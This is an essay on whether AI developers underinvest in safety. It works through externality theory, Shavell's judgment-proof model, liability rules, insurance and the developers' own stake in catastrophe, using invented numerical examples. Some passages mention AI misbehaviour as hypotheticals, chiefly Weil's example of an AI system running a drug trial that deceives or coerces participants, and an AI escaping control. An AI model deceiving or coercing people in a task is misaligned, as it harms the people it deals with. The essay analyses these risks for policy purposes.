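# Do AI developers underinvest in safety? The externality argument as economic theory and as induction from past markets

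## The argument and the two ways to read it

According to the externality argument, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, will spend too little on preventing a catastrophe because most of the harm would fall on other people. Since 2024, a charity, a legal scholar, scientific advisers to governments and an Australian minister have published versions of this argument, often to support a proposal such as stricter liability, regulation or donations to safety research.

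Several of them mention polluters, banks or tobacco companies, and it is often unclear whether the comparison is meant as evidence or illustration. The old industries might be the evidence, so that we expect AI developers to neglect other people's losses because chemical companies did. Or the argument might rest on economic theory, with the chemical companies only there to illustrate it. Someone who thinks that AI resembles no earlier industry has a good reply to the first version of the argument, but perhaps none to the second.

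### Externality, limited liability and being judgment-proof

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it, and that the deciders don't have to count. Suppose a man burns his hedge clippings, and the smoke costs his neighbours £40 in spoiled laundry and a spoiled afternoon. The council would have taken the clippings away for £10. Counting everyone's costs, he should have paid the £10, but he has no reason to. Economists would call this underinvestment in care, and it doesn't require him to wish his neighbours ill. For safety in general, underinvestment means spending less than the amount that minimises the total of safety spending and expected harm to everyone.

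If the neighbours could bill him £40, he would ring the council. The standard remedy for an externality is to make people pay for the harm they cause, but it fails when the bill is too large to collect.

One reason it fails is limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose only what they invested, whatever harm the company does. Suppose two sisters each put £10,000 into a company that runs a café. The café poisons a wedding party, and a court awards the guests £300,000. The company goes bankrupt and the sisters lose their £10,000 each, but the guests cannot claim the sisters' houses.

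The other is lack of money. A person is judgment-proof if they own less than the damages a court could order them to pay, so part of the harm can never be charged to them. A student with £800 in the bank who leaves a pan on the stove and burns down a block of flats is judgment-proof even though he has no company to shield him. He also has little reason to buy insurance, since the premium would cover losses he could never be made to pay. For that reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, treats compulsory insurance as the natural remedy. Any company is in the student's position once the harm exceeds what it owns, and limited liability then stops the victims from collecting the rest from its shareholders.

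### The argument applied to AI developers

Weil (2024), a legal scholar, states the argument about AI most plainly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, he writes that training and deploying frontier systems (the most capable ones) creates risks that the developers do not bear, up to an AI helping terrorists build a bioweapon. He calls this the core policy problem of frontier AI. It is an ordinary negative externality, and he wants the textbook response, which is to make whoever creates the costs bear them. He would do this through tort law, under which injured people sue for damages.

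Ordinary damages work for harms that a developer can afford to compensate. They fail when a catastrophe is so large that the award would bankrupt the developer or the legal system no longer functions. Weil gives the example of an AI system running a drug trial that deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. Suppose that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is another $2 billion, 200 times the compensation, and no court could collect it after the catastrophe. Weil treats the drug trial as a near miss and would have the court charge for the risk then, by adding $20 million in punitive damages for each victim.

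Weil's argument does not rest on premises about past industries, which he discusses mainly for contrast. A carbon tax suits climate change because carbon dioxide emissions are measurable, whereas nobody can yet measure how much a given decision at an AI company adds to the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American nuclear power producers and made them insure up to the cap. Weil rejects it as a model because, he argues, regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He takes this difference as a reason to charge AI developers for more of the risk.

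An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, makes the argument more briefly. The respondent says that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the whole economy and that nobody would hold them liable for the deaths if it escaped control, so they rush ahead and underinvest in safety "because of privatized profits but socialized harms". The respondent names no earlier industry either.

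Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, gets to a similar place with a little notation in a lecture of May 2026, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Let M be the effort that goes into mitigation, meaning anything that lowers the chance of extinction. Leigh's central claim is

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

or in words: a little more effort brings a larger benefit to society than to whoever pays for it. The chance of extinction depends in turn on two stocks, dangerous capability A and defensive capacity D; it rises with A and falls with D. Capability brings its owner profits or a strategic advantage. Defence, such as testing a model before release or research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, also protects rivals and future generations, who pay nothing for it. Left alone, then, markets buy too much A and too little D. Leigh applies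 the same inequality to governments, since each country gains from the others' caution and can hope that they will pay.

For an estimate of how much spending would be enough, he cites the economist Charles Jones. Some of Jones's calculations support spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the existential risk from AI even if future generations count for nothing, and his baseline case for purely selfish people supports more than 8 per cent.

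Leigh gives some historical examples. The Easter Islanders felled their last large trees, the Norse in Greenland kept raising cattle as the climate cooled, and rich countries met COVID short of protective equipment. But these societies put off protecting themselves, so the examples are some evidence about delay and little evidence about whether firms neglect harm to others. Leigh himself remarks that catastrophic risks have few close historical precedents, so he probably doesn't mean his argument to depend on them.

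Tom Barnes relies more openly on comparison. In *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for donors written at the charity Founders Pledge, Barnes (2024) describes the costs of AI as negative externalities like those of chemical companies that pollute rivers, or of large banks whose failure endangers everyone else. He grants that AI firms will do something about the risks, but says there are well-studied reasons to expect them to do too little. The charity's announcement, *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, states more bluntly that the companies are racing without appropriate caution. "Well-studied" could refer equally to a textbook proof or to research on banks and polluters.

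### What the International AI Safety Reports appeal to

The ambiguity is easiest to see in the most official version of the argument, the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which appeals to theory and to other industries in the same sentence. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the 96 experts who produced the report for the governments that met at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety.

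His main point there concerns competition. Training a leading model costs far more than running it. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, he gives an estimate of $40 million for training and a few cents per query. Such markets tend to reward whoever gets ahead first. He writes that economic theory and empirical studies have shown that highly competitive firms under these conditions tend to underinvest in safety. His example is the early airlines, which ran on thin margins and sometimes cut corners on safety procedures. He compares many of the harms from AI to those of pollution and tobacco, because society may bear the costs instead of the developer. He also reports the theory that protection encourages recklessness in companies so important that a government would have to rescue them, but concedes that the evidence is mixed. For harms that arrive late and are hard to foresee, he says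 the evidence is scarce and relies on theory.

Bengio also says that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market "are currently lacking". He relies instead on economic principles and studies from other fields, and claims only that they give "cause for concern". However, he adds that a company that releases risky models could lose its users' trust, so its long-run interest may favour safety more than the short-run pressure suggests.

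Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) rewrote this passage for the second edition and cut most of the history, including the airlines, the tobacco companies and the bailed-out firms. Under the heading of market failures, they now write that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is an AI system that helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent, where the victim bears costs that are not included in the cost of developing the product. They also dropped the admission that direct studies are lacking, although that gap does not seem to have been filled. The closest candidate among the works they cite on these incentives is a literature review of technical safety research at AI companies, which does not measure whether a company spends enough.

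For the general statement about diffuse and delayed harms, Bengio and colleagues cite a textbook on the theory of environmental policy, a review of the economics of tobacco regulation, and a paper on short-termism and the financial crisis. Pollution, cigarettes and banks are still there, but in the references rather than the prose. The claims are more cautious than before (market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between a company's incentives and what would be best for society), but they rest on much the same mixture of theory and precedent.

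### Theory or induction

It helps to write the argument out.

1. A company spends on safety only up to the point where a further dollar saves the company a dollar.
2. Most of the cost of a catastrophe would fall on others, and nobody will be able to charge the company for it.
3. Nothing else, such as conscience, reputation or regulation, makes up the difference.

Provided that more spending would in fact lower the risk, it follows that the company underinvests in safety.

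On the theoretical reading, that derivation is the whole argument. Its premises are general claims about incentives and don't refer to any particular industry, so the case would be just as strong if Barnes's guide left out the examples about rivers and banks. Steven Shavell's model of injurers who cannot pay for the harm they cause is the standard formal version.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) argues from economic theory alone, without evidence from past markets. It assumes that one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, and that all of them maximise profit. If the model gives a travel agency's customer bad legal advice, for example, the agency bears the loss rather than the provider. The provider gains from safety only through the fees it can negotiate. Because those fees return only part of the value its safety work creates, it may invest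 too little, whether judged by the industry's profit or by the welfare of the whole market. The competing firms, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because a firm with fewer costly accidents gains partly by taking sales from its rivals.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so the model cannot establish the externality argument. It is still a useful warning about the theoretical reading, because whether competition raises or lowers safety spending depends on who pays for accidents and what the spending is compared with. Neither can be determined by a general appeal to "economic theory".

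On the inductive reading, the derivation is valid, but theory alone can't show that its premises hold for real organisations. If we believe that companies ignore costs nobody charges them for, we believe it because polluters and banks behaved that way. A milder version of this reading accepts the premises as a fair simplification but questions whether the model's conclusion holds in the real world. A model leaves out nearly everything, and perhaps only experience with earlier markets can show us that the omissions seldom reverse the result. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, for example, supports its theoretical account of judgment-proof firms with studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of the effect. Frontier AI has had no comparable series of disasters to study.

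One way to find out which reading a person holds is to ask them to imagine that chemical companies had always cleaned up after themselves without legal pressure. If learning this would make them less confident that AI developers underinvest in safety, then their confidence rests partly on the record of past markets. A defender of the theoretical reading can answer that we would look for the premise that failed in the chemical industry, perhaps the third, about conscience, and ask whether it fails for AI too. That is a fair answer, but anyone who gives it accepts that history can be evidence about whether a premise holds.

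How to answer the objection that AI is unlike any earlier industry depends on which reading we choose. AI developers differ in many ways from the firms people compare them with. They sell software, their executives discuss catastrophe in public, and the catastrophe might kill them too. On the inductive reading, every relevant difference weakens the argument, because polluters are evidence about AI developers only to the extent that the two are alike. On the theoretical reading, a difference matters only if it makes a premise false. Selling software doesn't make any of the three premises false. Public worry about catastrophe might bear on the third, and the chance that developers would die too bears directly on the second. To object to the theoretical version, it isn't enough to say that AI is unprecedented; the objector has to say which premise is false as a result.

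This also creates a difficulty for some supporters of the argument, who insist that AI is new. If they reject the nuclear comparison because AI is too different, but cite river polluters as evidence, they need to explain why the difference undermines only the first precedent. They can avoid this by taking the theoretical reading and treating the polluters only as an illustration. But the first premise is a claim about how companies behave, so they would then need a reason to believe it that doesn't come from observing companies.

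## What the theory proves about firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Economists have proposed two ways to deal with the man burning hedge clippings. Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), would have taxed him £40 per bonfire, the amount of his neighbours' loss, and let him decide whether to light one.

Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the neighbours might not need a tax. They could offer the man burning his clippings £20 to have the council collect them for £10, and everyone would be better off. If the law instead gave the neighbours a right to clean air, he would pay the council himself, since that costs less than buying their permission to burn. The clippings go to the council either way, and the law determines only who pays. Coase stressed that this works only where bargaining takes little time and money. Four neighbours can manage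 it, but eight billion people can't strike a bargain with an AI company, because each of them would do better to let the others pay, and people not yet born can't take part at all.

Liability works like a tax that is due only after an accident. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil says a fuel tax works better than liability for exhaust fumes, which harm so many people so slightly that lawsuits are hopeless. Liability works better for car accidents, because a driver who runs someone over can be sued by the victim, and that prospect should make him drive carefully. Weil wants AI developers to be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world". But liability makes the driver careful because he or his insurer can pay for one injured pedestrian, and no AI company could pay for the loss of the world.

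### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined how liability affects people and companies whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. He observed that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because he loses $30,000 in both cases.

He turned this remark into a proof. A firm chooses how much care x to take, measured in money. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm L, and the firm has assets y. Suppose the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it looks only at average costs, so a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 weighs the same as losing $1 for certain.

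Counting everyone's losses, the best amount of care, x*, minimises

x + p(x)L

At that point, one more dollar of care would prevent one dollar of expected harm, so −p′(x*)L = 1, where p′ is the rate at which the probability changes with care.

Under strict liability the firm owes L after any accident, however careful it was, but if y is smaller than L it can pay only y. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)y

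and stops spending when −p′(x)y = 1, where one more dollar of care would save it one dollar in expected payments. The same dollar would save everyone together L/y dollars. Since y is less than L, that is more than a dollar, so the firm has stopped too soon. The proof uses the shape of p(x), the limit on what the firm can pay and the assumption that it minimises its own costs. It uses no fact about chemical companies or banks.

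Suppose an AI company has assets of y = 800 and could cause a catastrophe with harm of L = 5,000, with all sums in billions of dollars. If it spends x on safety, the risk of catastrophe is p(x) = 0.02·exp(−x/2), which starts at 2 per cent and halves with every 1.4 spent. The best spending for society is about 7.8, which leaves a risk of 0.04 per cent. The company spends only about 4.2, because it can lose at most its 800 in assets, and leaves a risk of 0.25 per cent, about six times as high. It saves 3.7 on safety, while the expected harm rises from 2 to 12.5.

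If the catastrophe were ten times worse, with L = 50,000, the best amount of care would rise to 12.4, but the company would still spend 4.2, because L doesn't appear in its calculation. As Weil points out in Noema, once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

The shortfall depends on how much the firm owns, as the table below shows for L = 5,000. The last two columns are for negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took less than the required care, here x*.

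| Assets | Care, strict liability | Risk | Care, negligence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| 800 | 4.2 | 0.25% | 4.2 | 0.25% |
| 2,000 | 6.0 | 0.10% | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| 5,000 | 7.8 | 0.04% | 7.8 | 0.04% |

Shavell also considers decision-makers who dislike risk. If their assets are close to L, they would presumably take more care than the risk-neutral firm, perhaps even more than x*, but if their assets are low enough, they too take no care.

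The same reasoning applies to whether a firm goes ahead with a project at all. Shavell's example is an electricity company with a hundred million dollars that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage. The invented AI company will launch any project worth more than 6.2 to it, since it expects to spend 4.2 on care and 2 on damages. At that level of care, the project's expected cost to everyone, including the company, is 16.7. The company will therefore launch a project worth 10, which leaves the world 6.7 worse off on average. This decision may matter more for AI than the amount of care, since the largest safety decision a developer makes could be whether to train or release a model at all.

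### What a negligence rule changes

Negligence gives a firm a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because taking the required care removes its liability altogether, whereas under strict liability care only makes paying less likely. The company with assets of 800 can spend 7.8 on the required care and owe nothing, but it will carry on as before because that has an expected cost of only 6.2. A company with 2,000 would face an expected cost of 8.0 if it were careless, so it spends the 7.8. Firms start taking the required care once their assets reach about 1,840, a little over a third of the harm, even though a firm of that size still couldn't pay for the accident.

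So a judgment-proof firm doesn't necessarily take too little care, because its care also depends on the liability rule. But the switching point rises with the harm. If L is 50,000, only a firm with assets of more than about 18,400 will comply. Courts must also know x*, which is hard when the developers themselves don't know how to make their systems safe.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses this advantage to defend negligence as the main rule for AI developers. He imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. A basic safety regime costing $10 million cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, an advanced one costing $50 million cuts it to 0.5 per cent, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million cuts it to 0.1 per cent. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive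 to adopt the advanced or comprehensive regime, depending on how well the courts' idea of reasonable care tracks the risk.

His figures support this for the advanced regime only. Under strict liability the developer would choose the basic regime, at an expected cost of $60 million: $10 million for safety and 1 per cent of its $5 billion. If the courts required the advanced regime, it would pay the $50 million and be free of liability. But the comprehensive regime costs $200 million, and with no safety measures the developer's expected loss is only 2 per cent of $5 billion, or $100 million. No rule that only threatens to take its assets could therefore make the comprehensive regime worth paying for. Yet that regime has by far the lowest expected total cost when everyone's losses are counted, at $400 million against more than $1 billion for either of the others.

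Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence, unlike strict liability, lets a company's lawyers tell its executives that thorough testing will help protect the firm from ruin. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how companies make decisions, and Shavell's model doesn't establish it.

### Insurance, if the insurer can see

Insurance could in principle close the gap completely. If the law makes the invented company insure against the full 5,000, and the insurer can see how much care the company takes, a fair premium is p(x)L. The company then minimises x + p(x)L and chooses x*. It pays 7.8 for care and a premium of 2, which it can easily afford. Like the student who burned down the flats, it wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily.

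If the insurer can't see the company's care, the result is much worse than having no insurance. The premium stays the same whatever the company does, and the insurer pays for any accident, so the company spends nothing on care. The risk rises to 2 per cent, eight times what it was without insurance, and the fair premium rises to 100.

An insurer can verify some kinds of care more easily than others. Shavell contrasts installing a safety device, which is easy to verify, with training the operators of a nuclear plant well, which isn't. An insurer could probably check that an AI company had run an agreed set of tests, but it would have more trouble finding out how seriously the staff took the results.

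Weil told AXRP that current insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that partial cover helps in proportion to its size when insurers observe care. Adding 10 in cover to the 800 that our company already has at stake raises its spending on care from 4.16 to 4.18.

Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and works for a company that underwrites AI, is more hopeful but doesn't expect the market to produce this result on its own. He thinks the full benefit would need a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly, to cover a few of them for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and that governments would have to bring this about with a carefully designed mandate.

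### When care uses up the assets at stake

Shavell treated care as effort, like a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce the driver's savings. But an AI company spends money on safety research, which leaves less for its victims to claim. In 1990 the economist Randolph Beard showed that, because of this effect, a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes can take too much care rather than too little.

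Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simplified version. After spending x, the firm has only y − x left to lose, so under strict liability it minimises

x + p(x)(y − x)

The slope of this cost is

1 − p(x) + p′(x)(y − x)

To find out whether the firm goes beyond x*, we put x* into the slope. We know that p′(x*) = −1/L, so the slope there is

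1 − p(x*) − (y − x*)/L

If this is negative, the firm's costs are still falling at x* and it will spend more than x*. That happens when

y − x* > (1 − p(x*))L

A dollar of care costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars, because with probability p(x) it would have lost that dollar to the victims anyway. But the firm counts only y − x of the harm instead of L, which weakens its incentive to take care. It takes too much care if the discount on care outweighs the neglected harm.

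In the invented example, the risk is 0.25 per cent, so the discount on care is only a quarter of a cent per dollar, while the company counts only about 16 cents of each dollar of harm. The left side of the condition is 792 and the right side is 4,998. The company spends 4.15 on care, compared with 4.16 in Shavell's version. Beard's result would apply only to a company with assets between about 5,006 and 5,008. A company with less takes too little care, and one with more can pay in full and returns to x*.

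The condition therefore fails whenever the harm far exceeds the company's assets, unless an accident is likely even with the best care. Our example company has assets worth about a sixth of the harm, so the condition would hold only if the risk at x* were above roughly 84 per cent. Shavell acknowledges Beard's effect in his 2005 paper and notes that it matters less when harm is less likely. The effect could be important for a builder who can almost pay for a common kind of accident, but it is a poor reply to the externality argument, which concerns unlikely catastrophes that no company could come close to paying for.

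The comparison between the two liability rules is less certain when care costs money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that a company takes more care under strict liability than under negligence if care costs money, and less if it doesn't. Miceli and Segerson also assume that care costs money, but find that negligence produces the efficient amount of care over a wider range of asset levels than strict liability does. So we shouldn't rely too heavily on the claim that negligence is the better rule for firms that can't pay.

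Another refinement supports the optimistic view somewhat more. Shavell points out that if victims could also collect the profits from an activity, the firm acts as though it had both its profits and its assets at stake. If our company stood to lose 400 in profits as well as its 800 in assets, it would spend 5.0 on care, which is more than 4.2 but well short of 7.8.

### Customers and strangers

So far the victims have had no dealings with the firm. *Minimum Asset Requirements* (Shavell, 2002) shows that the firm chooses x* without any help from insurers or regulators if the victims are its customers and know both how risky its product is and how much it could pay. They know they will bear any harm the firm can't cover, which has an expected value of p(x)(L − y), so they will buy only if the price is lower by that amount. The firm then loses p(x)y in expected damages and p(x)(L − y) in revenue,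 which add up to p(x)L, the full expected harm.

With our numbers, customers who understood the risk would pay the company 10.5 less at its present level of care. The company could recover most of that by spending another 3.7 on safety.

The mechanism fails if customers can't judge the risk, because the firm then gets no better price for being careful and goes back to taking too little care. It doesn't work at all for strangers, who buy nothing from the firm and so can't push down its price. Shavell finds that when strangers bear the harm, firms with few assets take too little care and the industry as a whole produces too much.

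This limits the externality argument. An AI company that sells a bank an unreliable model can expect to lose the bank's business, however little a court could collect from the company. But if someone used a chatbot to create a pandemic, most of the people killed would have no contract with the chatbot's developer. Even paying customers would consider only the danger to themselves and perhaps their families, a tiny share of the total.

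### Which rules AI developers face

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Strict liability might apply to some defects if courts treat AI models as products, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Developers' position is therefore closer to the last two columns of the table than to Shavell's main result, though a firm whose assets are small relative to the harm does equally badly in both.

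In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil faults current law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for making punitive damages hard to get. He would treat the building of frontier AI like blasting with dynamite, for which the law already imposes strict liability. The announcement of a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026) also includes compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he also proposes the charge for near misses. He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

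Shavell's model shows when this would work. Suppose that our company has ten near misses for every catastrophe, that care makes both rarer at the same rate, and that a court adds 420 in punitive damages for each near miss. A catastrophe costs the company its 800 and the ten near misses cost it 4,200, for a total of 5,000, so it faces the whole expected harm and chooses x*. It can also afford each charge of 420. But if the catastrophe would do 50,000 in harm, the charge for each near miss has to be 4,920, which is more than the company has, so it is judgment-proof again. It could afford the charge only if there were at least 62 near misses per catastrophe.

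Weil recognizes both weak points. He would award more in punitive damages where the measures that prevent the smaller harm would also help prevent the catastrophe, as "at the same rate" assumes. In a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, he concedes that liability works poorly for risks that are too large to insure and unlikely to come with any warning. A jury would also have to quantify a catastrophe that didn't happen. He thinks rough estimates are good enough, as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low.

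The legal obstacles are probably more serious. American courts allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. In Weil's example of the drug trial, the punitive damages were 200 times the compensation.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about what negligence covers. Weil argues that a court deciding a negligence claim looks for a precaution the developer should have taken, and that no such precaution exists when nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's supreme court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had pleaded that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible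 to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. If Ramakrishnan is right, negligence can reach the decision to release a model, although the threat of liability still works only if the developer owns enough to pay damages.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, starts from the nuclear precedent that Weil rejects. He proposes that developers alone should be strictly liable for AI catastrophes, up to a cap, so that insurers can cover them. He answers the worry that a cap encourages carelessness by noting that a company's solvency already caps what it can pay. In the model, this answer holds only if the cap is at least as high as the company's assets. A cap of 1,000 makes no difference to a company with 800, but without insurance a cap of 200 would cut its care from 4.2 to 1.4 and raise the risk to 1 per cent. Trout's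 proposal therefore needs insurers who can observe the risks they cover.

Two of Ramakrishnan's objections to relying on liability concern things Shavell's model leaves out. The firm in that model already knows p(x), whereas an AI developer has to find out how dangerous its system is. If a test gives alarming results, a victim's lawyer can use them to show that the developer knew of the danger. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore discourage the research that safety depends on. This is one reason Ramakrishnan wants regulation before release.

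He also points out that AI can benefit people who never pay for it. Under strict liability, developers would pay for harm to outsiders without being rewarded for these benefits, which might keep useful models off the market. That is a good reason to hesitate before taxing or suing AI companies for every harm. But it is a weaker objection to the claim that they underinvest in safety, because not every precaution reduces these benefits. Restricting who may use a model does, but protecting the model from theft takes nothing away from honest users.

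### The premises needed for AI

The proof would hold even for an industry with no history. Applying it to AI developers also requires several premises that no proof establishes, and each of them could be false.

1. Mathematical: a firm that minimises x + p(x)y takes less care than x* if y is less than L and some care is worth taking.
2. Mathematical: if the firm pays for care out of the assets at stake, it still takes too little care so long as y − x* is less than (1 − p(x*))L.
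3. Behavioural: AI companies choose their safety spending roughly as if they were minimising their own expected costs. Conscience or fear for their reputation doesn't lead them to spend much more.
4. Factual: spending more on safety, or holding back a model, would make a catastrophe less likely.
5. Factual: a catastrophe would do far more harm than the company could pay for, even counting the profits it would lose.
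6. Factual: the people who run the company don't stand to lose so much more than its assets, their own lives included, that they would take enough care anyway.
7. Factual: most victims would be strangers to the company, or customers who can't judge the risk, and they couldn't bargain with it beforehand.
8. Legal: courts can't collect the missing money from anyone else, or recover it in advance through punitive damages for near misses.
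9. Legal: neither regulators nor the criminal law force the company to take enough care, and negligence doesn't give it sufficient reason to.
10. Factual: no insurer both covers a large part of the harm and observes the company's care well enough to charge for it.

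## When the developers would die too

The owner of a chemical plant can avoid its pollution by living upstream. But an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers and their families too, so it is less obvious that they would neglect the danger.

Matthew Barnett raised this objection in June 2024 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want their donations and careers to do the most good. Barnes had announced the Founders Pledge guide there three days earlier. Barnett wrote that AI has negative externalities like any other technology, except that its good and bad effects will both be large. Because an existential risk threatens developers along with everyone else, he found it unclear why fully rational and informed developers would have an incentive to race dangerously. He thought the main risk came from a "knowledge problem", in which developers may act unwisely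 because nobody can easily predict what will happen when people use AI widely over a long period.

This objection could work even if AI developers were entirely selfish and no nicer than polluters, so long as they wanted to live.

Barnett's objection applies only to extinction or something close to it. A pandemic that killed one person in a hundred would leave most developers alive, and the $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's example needn't kill any of them.

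### Ignorance and externality call for different remedies

Suppose a man keeps a crate of fireworks in his kitchen, in a block of forty flats. If he believes they can't go off by accident, threatening to charge him for the damage will do little. He would move them if he thought they might kill him, so someone should show him what happens when a firework gets too warm. But he may know the risk and keep the crate because he makes £2,000 from it every November, which he thinks is worth a small chance of dying. In that case more information won't change his mind, but a charge for the danger to the other thirty-nine households might.

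Barnett draws the same distinction for AI. If the problem is a large negative externality, and the benefits to outsiders don't outweigh it, the solution could be a tax on AI development or regulation with a similar effect. If the problem is ignorance, the solution looks more like research into how AI will develop and affect the world.

The diagnosis matters a great deal for liability, because a company weighs possible damages by its own estimate of the risk. Executives who put the chance of a catastrophe at zero expect to pay nothing, however high the damages. A tax on large training runs would still affect them, since their companies would owe it whatever they believed. But a government would have to set the rate, and it may know no more about the risk than they do.

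Both diagnoses can be right at once, because an externality can cause ignorance. Suppose the invented company from the last section, which has assets of $800 billion, could run a $5 billion study that would uncover a flaw and so lower the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. The study is worth only $4 billion to the company, so the company doesn't run it. If the catastrophe would do $5 trillion in harm, the study is worth $25 billion to everyone combined. The company would release the flawed model out of ignorance, but it would be ignorant because most of the benefit of the study would go to other people.

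### What the developers' own lives add

How much the developers' own deaths change the calculation depends on the dollar value put on their lives. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses about $10 million per life, the figure American government agencies apply when they assess safety policies. This figure means that a typical American would pay about $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, not that anyone would agree to die for $10 million. The same valuation implies a payment of $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying, which is more than annual GDP per person.

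A company with 5,000 employees would therefore pay $500 million to spare them all a 1 per cent risk of death. For 340 million Americans, the sum is $34 trillion, or 68,000 times as much, and that leaves out the rest of the world and everyone not yet born. These totals come from multiplying Jones's figure, and he doesn't give them himself.

We can add the developers' own deaths to the example based on Shavell's model. Extinction would wipe out the company's 800 in assets even without a court judgment, and the lives of 5,000 employees add another 50. With 850 at stake instead of 800, the company raises its spending on care from 4.16 to 4.28, which leaves a risk of about 1 in 425. But the lives of 340 million Americans are worth 3.4 million on the same scale. The best level of spending is then 20.9, which would leave a risk of about 1 in 1.7 million. So Barnett is right that the developers bear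 some of the harm, but counting it closes very little of the gap between what the company spends and what would be best.

Jones would have purely selfish people spend large sums on safety, which might seem to favour Barnett. His rough calculation assumes that if everyone spends 1 per cent more on safety, the risk falls by at least 0.01 per cent of its level, that the risk is 1 per cent, and that the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 gives 1.8 per cent, which is roughly the share of income worth spending.

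By "selfish", however, Jones means only that people ignore future generations. In his model, one representative person decides for everybody, so everyone pays and everyone becomes safer. If one of 340 million people paid alone, each dollar would buy that person only one 340-millionth of the protection that a dollar from everyone would buy. Someone selfish in the ordinary sense would leave the paying to others. Jones writes that the AI companies' actions have huge externalities and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

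His simulations also illustrate the knowledge problem, since nobody knows which one describes the real world. In about a third of them, the best amount to spend is nothing, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

### The person who decides

The few people who decide on a launch can each weigh their own life against their own gain, and companies don't usually add up the value of their employees' lives first. Someone with young children and more money than they could ever spend might think no commercial victory is worth a 1 per cent chance of their whole family dying.

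Wealth probably strengthens this motive. In Jones's utility function, the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of what a person already consumes. Someone who consumes ten times the average would therefore give up more than a hundred times as much money as the average person for the same small gain in safety, which puts the value of their life above $1 billion. Jones chose the function to describe a whole economy, so it is only a rough guide to rich individuals.

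An executive also shares the cost of safety with the other shareholders. Suppose the founder of our company owns 2 per cent of it and decides how much it spends on safety. Each dollar the company spends costs him two cents, and in a catastrophe he would lose his life and his shares, which are worth $16 billion. The table shows how much he would choose to spend.

| Value of his own survival to him | Care (billions) | Risk of catastrophe |
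|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 1 in 400 |
| $1 billion | 4.3 | 1 in 425 |
| $100 billion | 8.1 | 1 in 2,900 |
| $1 trillion | 12.5 | 1 in 25,400 |
| $68 trillion | 20.9 | 1 in 1.7 million |

A founder who values his own life very highly is much safer than one who doesn't. But he would choose the best amount of care only if he valued his life at 6.8 million times the ordinary figure, because he pays 2 per cent of the cost of safety and suffers only one of the 340 million deaths. Sharing the danger removes the externality only if the people who decide bear as large a share of the harm as they do of the cost of preventing it, or value their own lives enough to make up the difference.

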